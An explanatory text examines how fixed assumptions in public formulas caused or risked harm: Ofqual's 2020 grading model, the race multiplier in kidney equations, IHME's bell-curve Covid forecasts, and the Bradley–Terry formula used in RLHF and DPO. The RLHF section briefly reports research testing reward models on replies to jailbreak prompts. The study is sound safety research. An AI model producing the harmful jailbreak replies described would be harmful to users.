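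We cannot tell from these figures how many grades were wrong. If a school gives its best pupil an A* and the formula gives her an A, either the formula has missed an exceptional pupil or the teachers have been optimistic. The data would be the same in both cases, and there are no exam results to show which is right. The search also covered only the top of each class, so it would have missed a pupil who received an unexpected U.

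Ofqual concluded that it could not correct these grades in advance and planned to rely on appeals, in which schools could submit other evidence about a pupil. Appeals were probably the right remedy, but they meant that pupils had to challenge their results after universities had seen them.

### Generous teachers and the withdrawal

Ofqual's main defence was that teachers' grades were too high. In 2019, 7.7% of A-level grades were A*s. Teachers' grades would have raised this to 13.9% in one year, and the share of grades at B or above from 51% to 65%. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had generally predicted how pupils would do on a good day. The education secretary had also directed Ofqual to keep results broadly in line with earlier years.

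Some schools graded much more generously than others. At one school, 48.5% of biology pupils had got an A or A* over the previous three years, and in 2020 the teachers gave every pupil one of those grades. Accepting the teachers' grades would have been unfair to pupils whose teachers had been stricter. There was no time to train teachers across the country to grade to a common standard.

Ofqual's formula lowered about 281,000 of the teachers' A-level grades (39.1%), left 58.7% unchanged and raised 2.2%. About 25,000 grades dropped by two or more. Ofqual emphasised that 96.4% of final grades were within one grade of the teachers' judgement, but a student can lose a university place over a single grade.

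Pupils received these results on 13 August 2020. After widespread protest, Ofqual withdrew them later that month, apologised for the distress, and gave each pupil the higher of the two grades, which for most was the teachers' grade. Ofqual's *Further evaluation of summer 2020 awarding* (2020) explains that the appeals process for unusual pupils was never needed.

Later evidence supports part of Ofqual's defence. Stratton and colleagues found that teachers' grades in 2020 were about half a grade higher on average than exam results in 2018 and 2019. They found no substantial new bias. Apart from earlier exam results, the pupil and school characteristics they examined explained less than 1% of the variation in A-level grades. Because nobody sat the exams in 2020, the study can't show which individual grades were right.

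Lowering all teachers' grades by half a grade would have brought the national average down without tying pupils to their school's history. But it would have left the biology class far ahead of classes with stricter teachers, and an average increase of half a grade is a poor guide to the increase at any one school. As a compromise, Ofqual could have used past results to identify schools with implausible grades, then asked those schools for evidence. It's uncertain whether Ofqual could have done this in time, with more than 700,000 A-level grades to check in a few weeks.

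### Whether the grading model meets the test

The assumption is easy to identify because Ofqual published the formula and later acknowledged that it depended on schools' results staying much the same from year to year. Using an alternative changed decisions when teachers' grades replaced the lower calculated ones, but this does not show that the teachers' grades were more accurate. The argument that the formula itself was wrong rests on pupils like the one in the class of 25, who could not get an A* because of her school's past results, however well she would have done.

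The harm from the A-level grades is harder to measure than the harm from Robodebt. Ofqual acknowledges that pupils and their families suffered considerable distress, and the withdrawal came only after universities had received the original results. The withdrawal reversed the downgrades, however, and no one can identify which pupils had received a lower grade than they would have earned. The grading model therefore meets the condition of recorded harm for the distress it caused, but the evidence that incorrect grades caused lasting harm is much weaker.

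People objected to more than the size of the errors. In an earlier study that Ofqual cites, 8.8% of A-level exam results were two or more grades away from what teachers had predicted. In 2020, about 3.5% of calculated grades were that far from the teachers' grades. Ofqual attributes the difference in public reaction to the exam itself. A pupil who does badly in an exam has at least had the chance to show what she knows, whereas in 2020 a pupil could lose a grade because of how other people at her school had done in earlier years.

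## Fixed formulas: race in kidney equations and symmetric epidemic curves

Ofqual's formula made it almost impossible for an outstanding pupil at a school with weak past results to get a top grade. Every formula rules out some possibilities, because fitting a model only changes the numbers in the formula.

In the hospital's weighted sum, stay = θ₀ + θ₁ × age + θ₂ × hip, the effect of one input cannot depend on another (there is no *interaction*), so a broken hip adds as many days at 50 as at 80. There is also no threshold, so age cannot start to matter at 75. The effect of age is symmetric, so ten more years add exactly as many days as ten fewer take away. Everyone with a broken hip gets the same addition, even if they heal at very different speeds.

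Suppose that patients without a broken hip stay an average of 3 days at age 50 and 5 days at age 80, while patients with a broken hip stay 6 and 14 days. If the records contain equal numbers of all four kinds of patient, a linear model fitted by least squares to age and hip fracture predicts 1.5, 6.5, 7.5 and 12.5 days, in the same order. Every prediction is off by 1.5 days, and more records would not reduce the error. Adding an age × hip term removes it, but the analyst has to think of adding one. A neural network could learn the interaction without being given that term, though it has an inductive bias of its own.

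In two documented cases, the fixed formula was part of a conventional statistical model. A kidney equation applied the same adjustment to every Black patient, and a forecast of Covid-19 deaths assumed that deaths would fall as fast as they had risen.

### How race entered the kidney equation

Doctors judge kidney function by the *glomerular filtration rate* (GFR), the volume the kidneys filter each minute, adjusted for body size. A GFR below 60 usually counts as chronic kidney disease. Measuring GFR requires injecting a marker substance and tracking how quickly the kidneys clear it. This is too laborious for routine care, so laboratories estimate GFR from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up in the blood as the kidneys fail. Muscular people produce more creatinine, so the same blood level can correspond to different GFRs in different people.

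The first widely used equation, from 1999, raised Black patients' estimates by about a fifth. Its developers reasoned that Black people have more muscle on average, a claim that Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026), in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, call a misconception without evidence. In 2009 a research group called CKD-EPI published a more accurate successor. For a man with more than 0.9 mg of creatinine per decilitre of blood, it is

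estimated GFR = 141 × (creatinine/0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.159 (if Black)

The group used least squares to relate the logarithm of measured GFR to age, sex, race and the logarithm of creatinine. The race term adds 0.148 to the predicted logarithm for Black participants, which multiplies their estimated GFR by 1.159. The term was there because Black participants had, on average, higher blood creatinine than others with the same measured GFR.

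The data came from ten studies of 8,254 people, 2,601 of whom were Black. Prospective kidney donors, who are healthy, made up 17% of the non-Black participants and 3% of the Black participants. Diabetes was also more common among the non-Black participants, at 37% compared with 11%. The regression did not account for which study each person came from, so some of the effect attributed to race may reflect how the studies recruited people.

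The developers looked for interactions but kept one only if the statistical evidence was very strong and it cut the overall error by at least 2%. No interaction with race made it into the equation. A pattern that mattered only for some Black patients could easily have failed that test.

Using a single multiplier means assuming that the adjustment should be the same percentage at every age and level of kidney function, so the multiplier adds about 3 points to an estimate of 18 and 14 points to an estimate of 90. It also means assuming that the same percentage is right for everyone recorded as Black, whether they are athletes or frail pensioners, and whether their families are from Lagos or Chicago.

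### A patient just above the threshold

In the United States, people who need a kidney start to gain waiting time when they begin dialysis or when their estimated GFR falls to 20 or below. Waiting time is one of the most important factors in who gets a kidney.

A 50-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.69 has an estimated GFR of 18.0 if he isn't Black, which is below the cutoff of 20, so he qualifies. If he is Black, his estimate is 18.0 × 1.159 = 20.9, and he doesn't qualify until his unadjusted estimate falls to 20/1.159 = 17.3. If that estimate falls by 2 points a year, he qualifies about 16 months later than a non-Black man with identical blood tests, who qualifies at 20.

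That delay would be defensible if his kidneys worked 16% better than the other man's. The multiplier was right on average in the data used to derive the equation, as least squares more or less guarantees for a group with its own term. The developers later tested the equation on 4,050 people from 12 other studies. Estimates for Black participants were typically 3.7 points too high with the multiplier and 7.1 points too low without it, so a smaller multiplier would have been more accurate than either the original one or none.

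The multiplier did worse closer to the threshold. *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient* (2021) examined Black Americans with a measured GFR between 15 and 45. Their measured GFR averaged 31.8, and the equation gave 34.9 with the multiplier and 30.1 without it. A multiplier of about 1.06 would have matched the measured average.

The race multiplier also worked poorly outside the population it was derived from. Umeukeje, Koonce and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI*, found 11 studies that compared the 2009 equation's estimates with measured GFR in Black adults. By the reviewers' count, the estimates were less biased without the multiplier in ten of the studies, and the exception used the data used to develop the equation. Among 494 adults in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and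 Ivory Coast, removing the multiplier cut the average overestimate from 13.3 points to zero.

The tally of ten is a little too high. In one of those studies, from the United States, estimates for participants without HIV went from 5.1 points too high to 8.2 too low when the multiplier was removed. Umeukeje and colleagues also caution that creatinine probably overestimates kidney function in sicker people generally. Removing the multiplier lowers the estimate, so it can bring the result closer to the truth by coincidence.

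### What the new equation did to everyone's estimates

In 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force on the race term, and the following year it recommended a new equation that CKD-EPI had fitted to the same 8,254 people without using race. Tufts Medicine's *Estimating equations* lists it as one of the two most commonly used equations as of 2025. For the same kind of man, it is

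estimated GFR = 142 × (creatinine/0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age

The 50-year-old now has an estimate of 19.1, whatever his race. If he is Black, he qualifies for waiting time. But a non-Black man of the same age whose old estimate was 19.0 now has an estimate of 20.2 and no longer qualifies.

The table gives the developers' results for the same 4,050 people, of whom 579 were Black. The error is the median difference from measured GFR. Cystatin C is a protein in the blood that also builds up when the kidneys fail.

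| Equation | Error, Black participants | Error, others | Within 30% of measured GFR, Black participants | Within 30%, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, with the multiplier | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 85.1% | 89.5% |
| 2009, multiplier dropped | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 86.4% | 89.5% |
| 2021, creatinine | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 87.2% | 86.5% |
| 2021, creatinine and cystatin C | 0.1 too low | 2.9 too high | 90.5% | 90.8% |

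As in the dose example, a formula fitted by least squares with no term for race falls somewhere between the two groups. When the developers varied the share of Black participants in the data, the errors for each group changed, but the gap between the groups did not.

These shifts are the main argument against removing the term. Its developers projected that the 2021 creatinine equation would class about 600,000 more Black adults in the United States as having chronic kidney disease, and over 3 million fewer adults of other races. Some of those 3 million may miss treatment they need. Dropping the multiplier from the older equation, as some hospitals did before 2021, lowers only Black patients' estimates, and by more than the 2021 equation does. *Prevalence of Chronic Kidney Disease Among Black Individuals in the US* calculated that this would put about 981,000 more Black adults below a GFR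 of 60.

A lower estimate of kidney function can help a patient get onto a transplant list, but it can also limit drug treatment, because doctors reduce or withhold many medicines when the kidneys are weak. *Update on the Assessment of GFR in Patients with Cancer* (2025) describes a simulation with ten cancer drugs and the records of 340 Black patients from early-stage trials. Dropping the race multiplier raised the number who would have had a reduced dose or no treatment by 61% to 163%, depending on the drug. For diabetes drugs, *Impact of Removing Race Coefficient from Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimation Equations* (2025) found that the 2021 equation made very little difference to 300 Black patients. The two results don't really conflict, because the 2021 equation lowers Black patients' estimates by less than dropping the multiplier does, and the drugs have different cut-offs. Neither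 result establishes which dose was right, because if the old estimate was too high, the dose based on it was also too high.

Measuring cystatin C avoids most of this trade-off. In the developers' test, adding it nearly eliminated the typical error for Black participants and improved accuracy for both groups. Later evidence mostly supports this. *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C* (2026), a study of people in England with moderate kidney disease, found two recent creatinine equations less accurate for Black participants than for white ones, but found no evidence of an ethnic difference for any equation that included cystatin C. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* (2024) pooled earlier tests of the combined equations and found the same average error, 1.8 points too high, in Black and non-Black participants.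 However, the margin of error for Black participants ran from 6.1 points too high to 2.6 too low, so the true average errors of the two groups could still differ.

A second blood test costs money, and many laboratories do not yet run it routinely. But it provides information about the patient's own kidneys that adding or removing a race term cannot provide.

### Giving back the waiting time

Changing the equation does not restore the waiting time that candidates have already lost. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the US transplant system, banned race-based estimates for kidney candidates from 27 July 2022, and in December 2022 it added a requirement to restore lost time. According to OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations*, every kidney programme had from 5 January 2023 to 3 January 2024 to search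 its list for Black candidates whom the old calculation had delayed, and to backdate their waiting time. To qualify, a candidate needs a record of an estimate above 20 that would have been 20 or less without the race term. The 50-year-old would qualify with an old laboratory report that showed both 20.9 and 18.0.

Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues published a national evaluation in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in March 2026. HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* (2026) gives the fullest account of the results. The study covered 181,314 adults on the waiting list between January 2022 and June 2025, including 56,344 Black adults. It used an *interrupted time series*, which fits separate trends to the months before and after a policy to detect any jump where they meet.

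Programmes backdated the waiting time of 21,119 candidates. The median gain was 1.7 years, the largest was 21.2, and the total was 51,061. When the policy began, the transplant rate among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 7.0). It then fell by 0.1 a month. The rate for everyone else fell equally fast, so the decline isn't a sign that the policy's effect was wearing off.

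The study found no significant change in the transplant rate for other candidates, who compete for the same scarce kidneys. The interval ran from a fall of 1.8 per 1,000 to a rise of 0.7. If every extra kidney had come from these candidates, their rate would have fallen by roughly 2.4 per 1,000, since they outnumber Black candidates by more than two to one. A one-for-one transfer is therefore unlikely, but a smaller loss is possible. Total transplants were growing over the period, which would have softened any effect. The study had no randomised comparison group, so something else that changed for Black candidates in early 2023 could explain part of the jump. *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications* (Lyden, Miller and colleagues, 2024) supports the main finding. It analysed 166,099 candidates and found that transplants rose for Black candidates but not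 for similar candidates of other races.

### How many people the repair missed

Nobody knows how many eligible patients went without credit. Khazanchi told The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) that fewer than one in three Black candidates had received any, which surprised him. Jesse Schold of the University of Colorado found a similar share, 32% of Black candidates' listings, as Glasgow (2026), in *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting*, reports. (The published totals of 21,119 and 56,344 would give 37%, so the lower figures presumably count candidates differently.)

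The other two-thirds were not all overlooked. Some never had an estimate between the two cut-offs because they first learned they had kidney disease when their kidneys failed and they needed emergency dialysis. Others had the right test years ago at a clinic whose records the transplant programme couldn't find.

Obayemi and colleagues studied this at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago. Of 274 Black patients the programme reviewed, 109 received credit, while 104 had no qualifying laboratory results in its records. Another 26 had already had a transplant, 26 had left the list and nine had died. All 274 are termed "eligible" in the abstract, but in the methods section they are the Black patients on the waiting list. The 104 therefore include both patients who never qualified and patients who did but whose proof was lost, in unknown proportions.

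Schold points out that patients with better access to care probably had more old test results to find. If so, the repair favoured people who were already better off. Programmes also varied in how many candidates they credited, which might reflect differences in their patients or in how thoroughly they searched. OPTN has since tightened the rules. *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements* (2025) requires each programme to have a written protocol specifying which sources it will search, and to record the results in the candidate's file.

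The race multiplier meets all three conditions for a harmful assumption. The equation is public, dropping the term changed when more than 21,000 people qualified, and there is a record of how much waiting time each of them lost. But the credit is based on the estimate a non-Black patient with the same creatinine would have received, not on measured GFR, which hardly anyone had. Some of those who got time back may therefore have had a true GFR above 20 on the date from which they were credited.

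The effect on survival is much less certain. By June 2025, 7,484 of the credited candidates had received a kidney, but many would have received one later without the credit. Obayemi and colleagues write that the credits "undoubtedly saved the lives" of patients, yet their study had no comparison group. Lyden and colleagues found no apparent difference in waiting-list deaths between Black and non-Black candidates after the policy began, though most of the credited candidates were still waiting at the time. The records cover only people who reached a waiting list, so these figures leave out anyone whose doctor never referred them because their estimated kidney function looked too healthy.

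### An epidemic that had to end as fast as it began

In March 2020 the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre at the University of Washington, began to forecast Covid-19 deaths and hospital demand for each US state. Its first model was a fitted curve that did not represent how people infect one another. It set

total deaths by day t = (p/2) × (1 + erf(a(t − m)))

where erf, the error function, is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1, p is the final death toll, m is the day on which deaths peak and a sets how steep the curve is. Daily deaths are the slope of this curve,

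(ap/√π) × exp(−a²(t − m)²)

which is a bell curve. Here the bell describes the course of an epidemic over time, not the spread of errors around a forecast. As many people die 20 days after the peak as 20 days before it, and exactly half of all deaths come before the peak. If 30,000 people have died by then, the formula puts the final toll at 60,000. If deaths actually fall half as fast as they rose, another 60,000 people die after the peak and the toll is 90,000.

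The textbook epidemic model from earlier, with growth rate β − 1/D, shows why infections are likely to fall slowly. With a transmission rate β of 0.3 and an infectious period D of 10 days, the growth rate is 0.2 a day and infections double every three and a half days. If a lockdown cuts transmission by three-quarters, the rate becomes 0.075 − 0.1 = −0.025, and infections take four weeks to halve. Even if transmission stopped, the rate could not go below −0.1, whereas a bell curve's percentage decline gets steeper every day without limit.

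IHME had reasons for its choice. When it built the model, Wuhan was the only place in its data where deaths had clearly peaked, and a very strict lockdown there had brought them down quickly. The forecasts were also meant to help hospitals prepare for the peak, and for that purpose the rise matters more than the fall.

IHME's first forecast, on 26 March, was about 81,000 US deaths over four months, with a range of 38,000 to 162,000. By 8 April it had lowered the forecast to about 60,000 by early August, with a range of 31,000 to 127,000. The actual count passed 60,000 before the end of April and 150,000 before early August. Roman Marchant and colleagues compared next-day forecasts from early versions of the model with each state's actual deaths, and found that as many as 70% of the counts fell outside ranges that should have contained 95% of them. Most states had not yet reached their peak,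 so the symmetric curve can't explain those misses. They suggest that IHME was also far too confident in its fit.

Deborah Birx, who coordinated the White House's response to the virus, discussed IHME's forecasts at a press briefing on 31 March. During April IHME loosened the curve to allow longer peaks, and in early May it added a model of transmission. Its forecast of deaths by early August then rose from about 72,000 to about 134,000. IHME attributed much of the increase to states easing their restrictions, so the increase doesn't measure the effect of the bell curve alone.

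It is hard to show that the curve hurt anyone. A forecast that deaths would soon vanish could have encouraged a governor to reopen early or a hospital to send staff home. But officials had other forecasts, and strong economic and political reasons to reopen. An investigator would need minutes or emails showing that a particular decision depended on the low forecast, and then an estimate of how many people fell ill because of that decision. Without this evidence, the curve meets only the first of the three conditions, which it meets because IHME published its formula.

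## The formula that turns human preferences into a training signal

Developers who tune language models on human preferences usually use a formula that gives each answer a single score for everyone. This assumption is broader than the one behind the race multiplier, which applied one percentage to everyone recorded as Black.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the standard method for training language models on human preferences, known as RLHF. Developers first teach a language model to follow instructions. They then show people pairs of answers to the same question, record which answer each person prefers, and use these choices to train a *reward model*, a program that scores answers. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. RLHF is now only one part of how developers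 tune language models. Where a program can check whether an answer is right, they can train on the result of that check instead.

### From choices to scores

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the *Bradley–Terry model* sets

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The probability that a rater prefers one answer to another is a logistic function of the gap between the answers' scores. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 5 gives 99.3%. Developers fit the scores by maximum likelihood. In practice, a neural network computes each score from the text, so it can also score answers that nobody has rated.

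The formula assumes one number sums up everything people like or dislike about an answer. It also assumes all raters share that number, so it treats any disagreement between them as noise. And it rules out cycles in majority preferences. Suppose a third of raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A, although every rater is consistent. The formula's best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split for every pair.

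### A slight preference against a strong one

Suppose our hospital tunes a chatbot for patients about to go home. Answer A is a short reassurance, and answer B also explains how to arrange home care. The 60% of raters who have help at home slightly prefer A, which gives them a gain of 1. The 40% who live alone strongly prefer B, which gives them a gain of 5.

If all raters pick the answer they prefer, A wins 60% of the comparisons. The formula matches this when r_A − r_B = ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, so training favours A. But B has the higher average benefit, at 0.4 × 5 = 2.0 compared with 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for A.

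If raters had reported their gains as numbers, least squares would have recovered these averages and favoured B. In the dose example, the average was close to what the majority needed, but here it protects the minority because it reflects the size of their gains.

The result also depends on how reliably people choose. If each group follows the Bradley–Terry formula with its own gap, the majority picks A only 73% of the time, while the minority almost always picks B. A then wins 44% of the comparisons, and B's fitted score is 0.24 higher than A's. B is correctly ranked first, but the true average gap is much larger, at 1.4. How consistently people choose gives some information about how much they care. If every gain were three times as large, the majority would choose A more consistently, and A would again win, with 57% of the comparisons.

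### The voting rule inside the formula

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out how the formula ranks many answers when raters differ in ways the data do not record. With unlimited data and scores free to take any value, it ranks answers by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each answer by the chance that a random rater prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative.

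Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the best fit, no small change to an answer's score can improve the likelihood. For an answer y, this requires

Borda count of y = average over alternatives z of 1/(1 + e^−(r_y − r_z))

The right-hand side rises with r_y, so the answer with the higher Borda count always has the higher score.

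Borda count can be a sensible rule because it favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. But it gives little weight to how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that tunes a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' choices. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, the US government's aid for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less, which slightly helps most users but seriously harms those who can't afford college without a grant.

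The ranking also depends on which alternatives the raters saw. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two equal groups disagree about which of two answers is better. Raising a third answer's share of the comparisons from 2% to 4% reverses the ranking of the other two, even with unlimited data. Near-copies of an answer can have a similar effect, which matters because language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer. Borda count also rewards dishonesty, because a rater who likes A best and B second can help A by marking B as worse than a plainly bad answer.

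Some published examples depend on very small margins. Shirali and colleagues describe three equal groups of readers. One strongly prefers long summaries, one strongly prefers short ones, and one slightly prefers medium ones. Long and short summaries have the highest average benefit, but Borda count ranks medium first. By the paper's numbers, medium beats each of the others in only 50.3% of comparisons.

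They found a larger conflict in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They used the replies to estimate how much Republicans, Democrats and everyone else favoured each of the four possible answers. Borda count ranked the third answer first, although it was no group's favourite. The average ranked "not at all likely" first. The researchers picked this question from many, so the example shows that the two rules can disagree about real opinions but not how often they do.

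### What pairwise choices cannot reveal

If the strengths of preference in the hospital example were swapped, the 60% would gain 5 from A and the 40% would gain 1 from B. A would still win 60% of the comparisons if people always picked what they prefer, but it would now also have the higher average benefit, 3.0 to 0.4. The comparison records are the same in both cases, so no analysis of them can show which answer is better on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that every method that uses only anonymous comparisons will rank the averages wrongly for some population, however much data it has.

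An even split among raters is just as ambiguous, since it can come from people who don't care or from two camps with strong opposite views. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) also considers that raters may have seen no real difference between the options but had to choose one. It tries to separate lasting differences between people from the randomness in each person's choices, and adds that statistics cannot settle what those differences mean morally.

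Linking two choices to the same person helps distinguish indifferent people from those with strong views. If everyone answers the same question twice, indifferent people will repeat their choice about half the time, while people with strong views nearly always will. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) reports that raters must rank three or more answers before anyone can identify the types of rater. That requirement seems too strong, because Halpern and colleagues describe results in which two comparisons per person are enough, given some assumptions about how people's preferences relate to the features of an answer.

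### Tuning without a reward model

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the reward model but keeps the formula. With the usual penalty for straying, the ideal tuned model gives an answer y the probability

p_new(y) ∝ p_old(y) × e^(r_y/β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Rearranging gives

r_A − r_B = β × [ln(p_new(A)/p_old(A)) − ln(p_new(B)/p_old(B))]

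DPO replaces the score gap in the Bradley–Terry formula with the right-hand side, then fits the language model directly to people's choices. It therefore still assumes that all raters share one set of scores. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with enough data, DPO raises the probabilities of answers in the order of their Borda counts.

They also identify the approximation that would make DPO maximise average benefit, namely that the average of people's choice probabilities equals the choice probability of a person with the average gain. In the version of the hospital example where raters hesitate, the average probability of choosing A is 44%, but a person with the average gain would choose A only 20% of the time.

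Tuning can also exaggerate a majority. Suppose the chatbot initially gives A and B equal probability. With β = 0.1 and the score gap of 0.41, tuning raises the odds of A over B to 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so a 60–40 split among raters becomes a 98–2 split in the chatbot's answers. RLHF does the same if its last step reaches the ideal model. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers also reduce each pair to a majority vote before fitting, which discards the 40%.

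### Finding the groups

One remedy is to treat the rater's type as a latent variable. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes methods that infer the hidden types while training a separate version of the language model for each. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) mentions a related method, MixDPO, which learns how sensitivity to the difference between two answers varies across the population. Finding the groups helps only if the hospital responds to each one differently, as with the two kinds of patient in the dose example. To show answer B to people who live alone, it would have to know who they are.

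If everyone must get the same model, Shirali and colleagues can partly correct DPO using pairs of choices made by the same person. With a judgement from every type of rater on every pair, they can recover the average exactly, given enough data, but only by using the cases where all types agree. Suppose one rater from each of two equal groups compares A with B, and their gaps are 1 and −5. Both choose A about 0.5% of the time and both choose B about 27% of the time. The logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second is −4, the sum of the two gaps. The raters disagree in the other 73% of cases, which the method discards. Shirali and colleagues prove that no direct method of this kind can use those cases and still get the average right. Training a separate reward model for each type avoids discarding them but takes more computing and storage.

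### Scores with a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose giving each answer a distribution of scores instead of a single score. Developers can treat a wide distribution as a sign that something unrecorded is affecting people's choices.

They tested this on a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Raters had chosen the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. A reward model trained on both halves gets no information about which goal applied to each comparison. The researchers then gave it pairs of replies to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and counted how often it scored the harmful reply above the safe one.

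| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful reply | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution, ranked by average | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution, ranked by low end | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Ranking answers by the low end of their distribution, which penalises those that do badly under either goal, roughly halved the failures and lowered accuracy by two points. Ranking by the distribution's average was worse than using a single score, so the distribution alone did not help. The text could explain 63% and 53% of the variation in scores on the separate halves of the data, but only 41% on the combined data, so the method detected that something was missing.

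This is good evidence that mixing unlabelled goals can damage a reward model. It is weaker evidence about disagreement between people, because the researchers combined two sets of instructions, not two groups with different values. They also tested only the reward models, without using them to tune a chatbot.

This kind of caution wouldn't necessarily help the patients who live alone. It would favour the answer that is received least badly in the worst case, and that answer could be bland.

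### Timing the raters

People tend to choose faster when they care more. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses this to measure how strongly people prefer one answer to another. In its model, which comes from psychology, evidence builds up with some randomness towards one answer or the other, and the person chooses when it reaches a fixed boundary. When the difference in benefit is larger, the evidence drifts more strongly towards one answer and the person chooses sooner. At the hospital, raters who live alone would pick B quickly, while the others would take longer to pick A.

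The team proved that choices and response times together reveal the average preference, even if each anonymous person makes only one choice. In simulations, the error of their method kept falling as the data grew, while the error of the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit levelled off.

They also used 13,793 real choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. The target was the average of the preferences estimated separately for each person. They measured closeness to it by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of weights point in exactly the same direction. The ordinary fit was already close, at about 0.993 to 0.994, and their method, which used timing, reached about 0.998.

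The remedy removes one assumption that raters are alike but adds another, which is that they all have the same boundary, meaning they are equally cautious. Reading time also complicates the method for chatbot answers, since a long answer takes longer to judge however strongly someone feels about it. The team discusses adjustments for both problems. Standard preference datasets do not yet record response times, so nobody can apply the method to them.

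In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) use response times to adapt a reward model to a new person from a few examples. They say this is impossible from choices alone, but their proof covers only a simplified, single-layer network. Under their assumptions, ordinary logistic regression on enough of one person's choices would recover that person's scores, so the proof shows a limit of the network and doesn't show that the choices lack the information.

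### Other voting rules

Developers can also drop the scores and work directly with the percentages. *Nash learning from human feedback* searches for a model that, on average, at least half of raters would prefer to any other model, based on their answers. In the cycle of three answers, that model gives each answer a third of the time. Halpern and colleagues also describe a version of the Bradley–Terry fit that gives less weight to answers with many near-copies, though someone has to define how similar two answers must be to count as near-copies.

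Researchers compare such rules by their *distortion*, the worst-case ratio of the best possible average benefit to the average benefit the rule achieves. Halpern and colleagues report results from *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) for raters who each follow the Bradley–Terry formula with their own scores. Here η measures how sharply people's choices respond to differences in benefit. When η is large, RLHF without the penalty for straying has a distortion of at least about η. Nash learning's distortion is at most about η/2, and no rule that sees one comparison per person can guarantee better. At η = 20, in the worst case, RLHF delivers about a twentieth of the best possible average benefit or less, while Nash learning delivers at least about a tenth.

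These figures describe the most unfavourable populations, not typical ones. Nash learning also doesn't solve the hospital's problem, because when there are only two answers and 60% of raters choose A, it picks A every time, as Borda count does.

### How good the approximation is

Lambert calls the Bradley–Terry formula a useful approximation of human preferences that often works well in RLHF. Siththaranjan and colleagues give this some theoretical support. They prove that the formula ranks answers by average benefit if people's deviations from the average are independent from answer to answer and follow the same, reasonably ordinary distribution for each. These conditions may roughly hold when raters judge whether an explanation is clear. They don't hold in the Pell Grant case, where one group gains far more than the other from a particular piece of information.

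The average may also be the wrong target. Averaging requires comparing one person's gain with another's, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. If a small group badly wants a chatbot to insult the group's opponents, giving less weight to strong feelings is an advantage. A hospital could reasonably use the formula for tone and length, and separately check whether answers include information that a minority needs.

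Nobody appears to have traced real-world harm to the formula. The low-income students are hypothetical, and the jailbreak results come from laboratory tests of reward models. The formula is public, so it meets the first of the three conditions for a harmful assumption. Experiments show that alternatives to the formula change which answers a reward model scores higher, but they don't show that using one would have changed what happened to anyone.

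To show harm, an investigator would need the raters' original choices, some record of who made them, a second model tuned with a different rule, and evidence that users lost something because of the first model's answers. The investigator would also have to rule out other causes, such as a severe shortage of raters from the affected group. Users, like the patient who never got a case manager, may not know what they missed.

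## Assuming that errors and events are independent

The Bradley–Terry fit multiplies the probabilities of raters' choices. As with the hospital stays, this is valid only if the cases are independent. When cases share a cause, multiplying their probabilities can make it look almost impossible for them all to go wrong together.

### One in 73 million

In November 1999 a jury at Chester Crown Court convicted Sally Clark, a solicitor, of smothering her two infant children. The paediatrician Roy Meadow had testified that in a family like hers, the chance of a cot death, or sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS), was 1 in 8,543. He squared this to get 1 in 73 million for two such deaths. Watkins reports in *Conviction by mathematical error?* that the forensic evidence conflicted and the jurors split 10–2.

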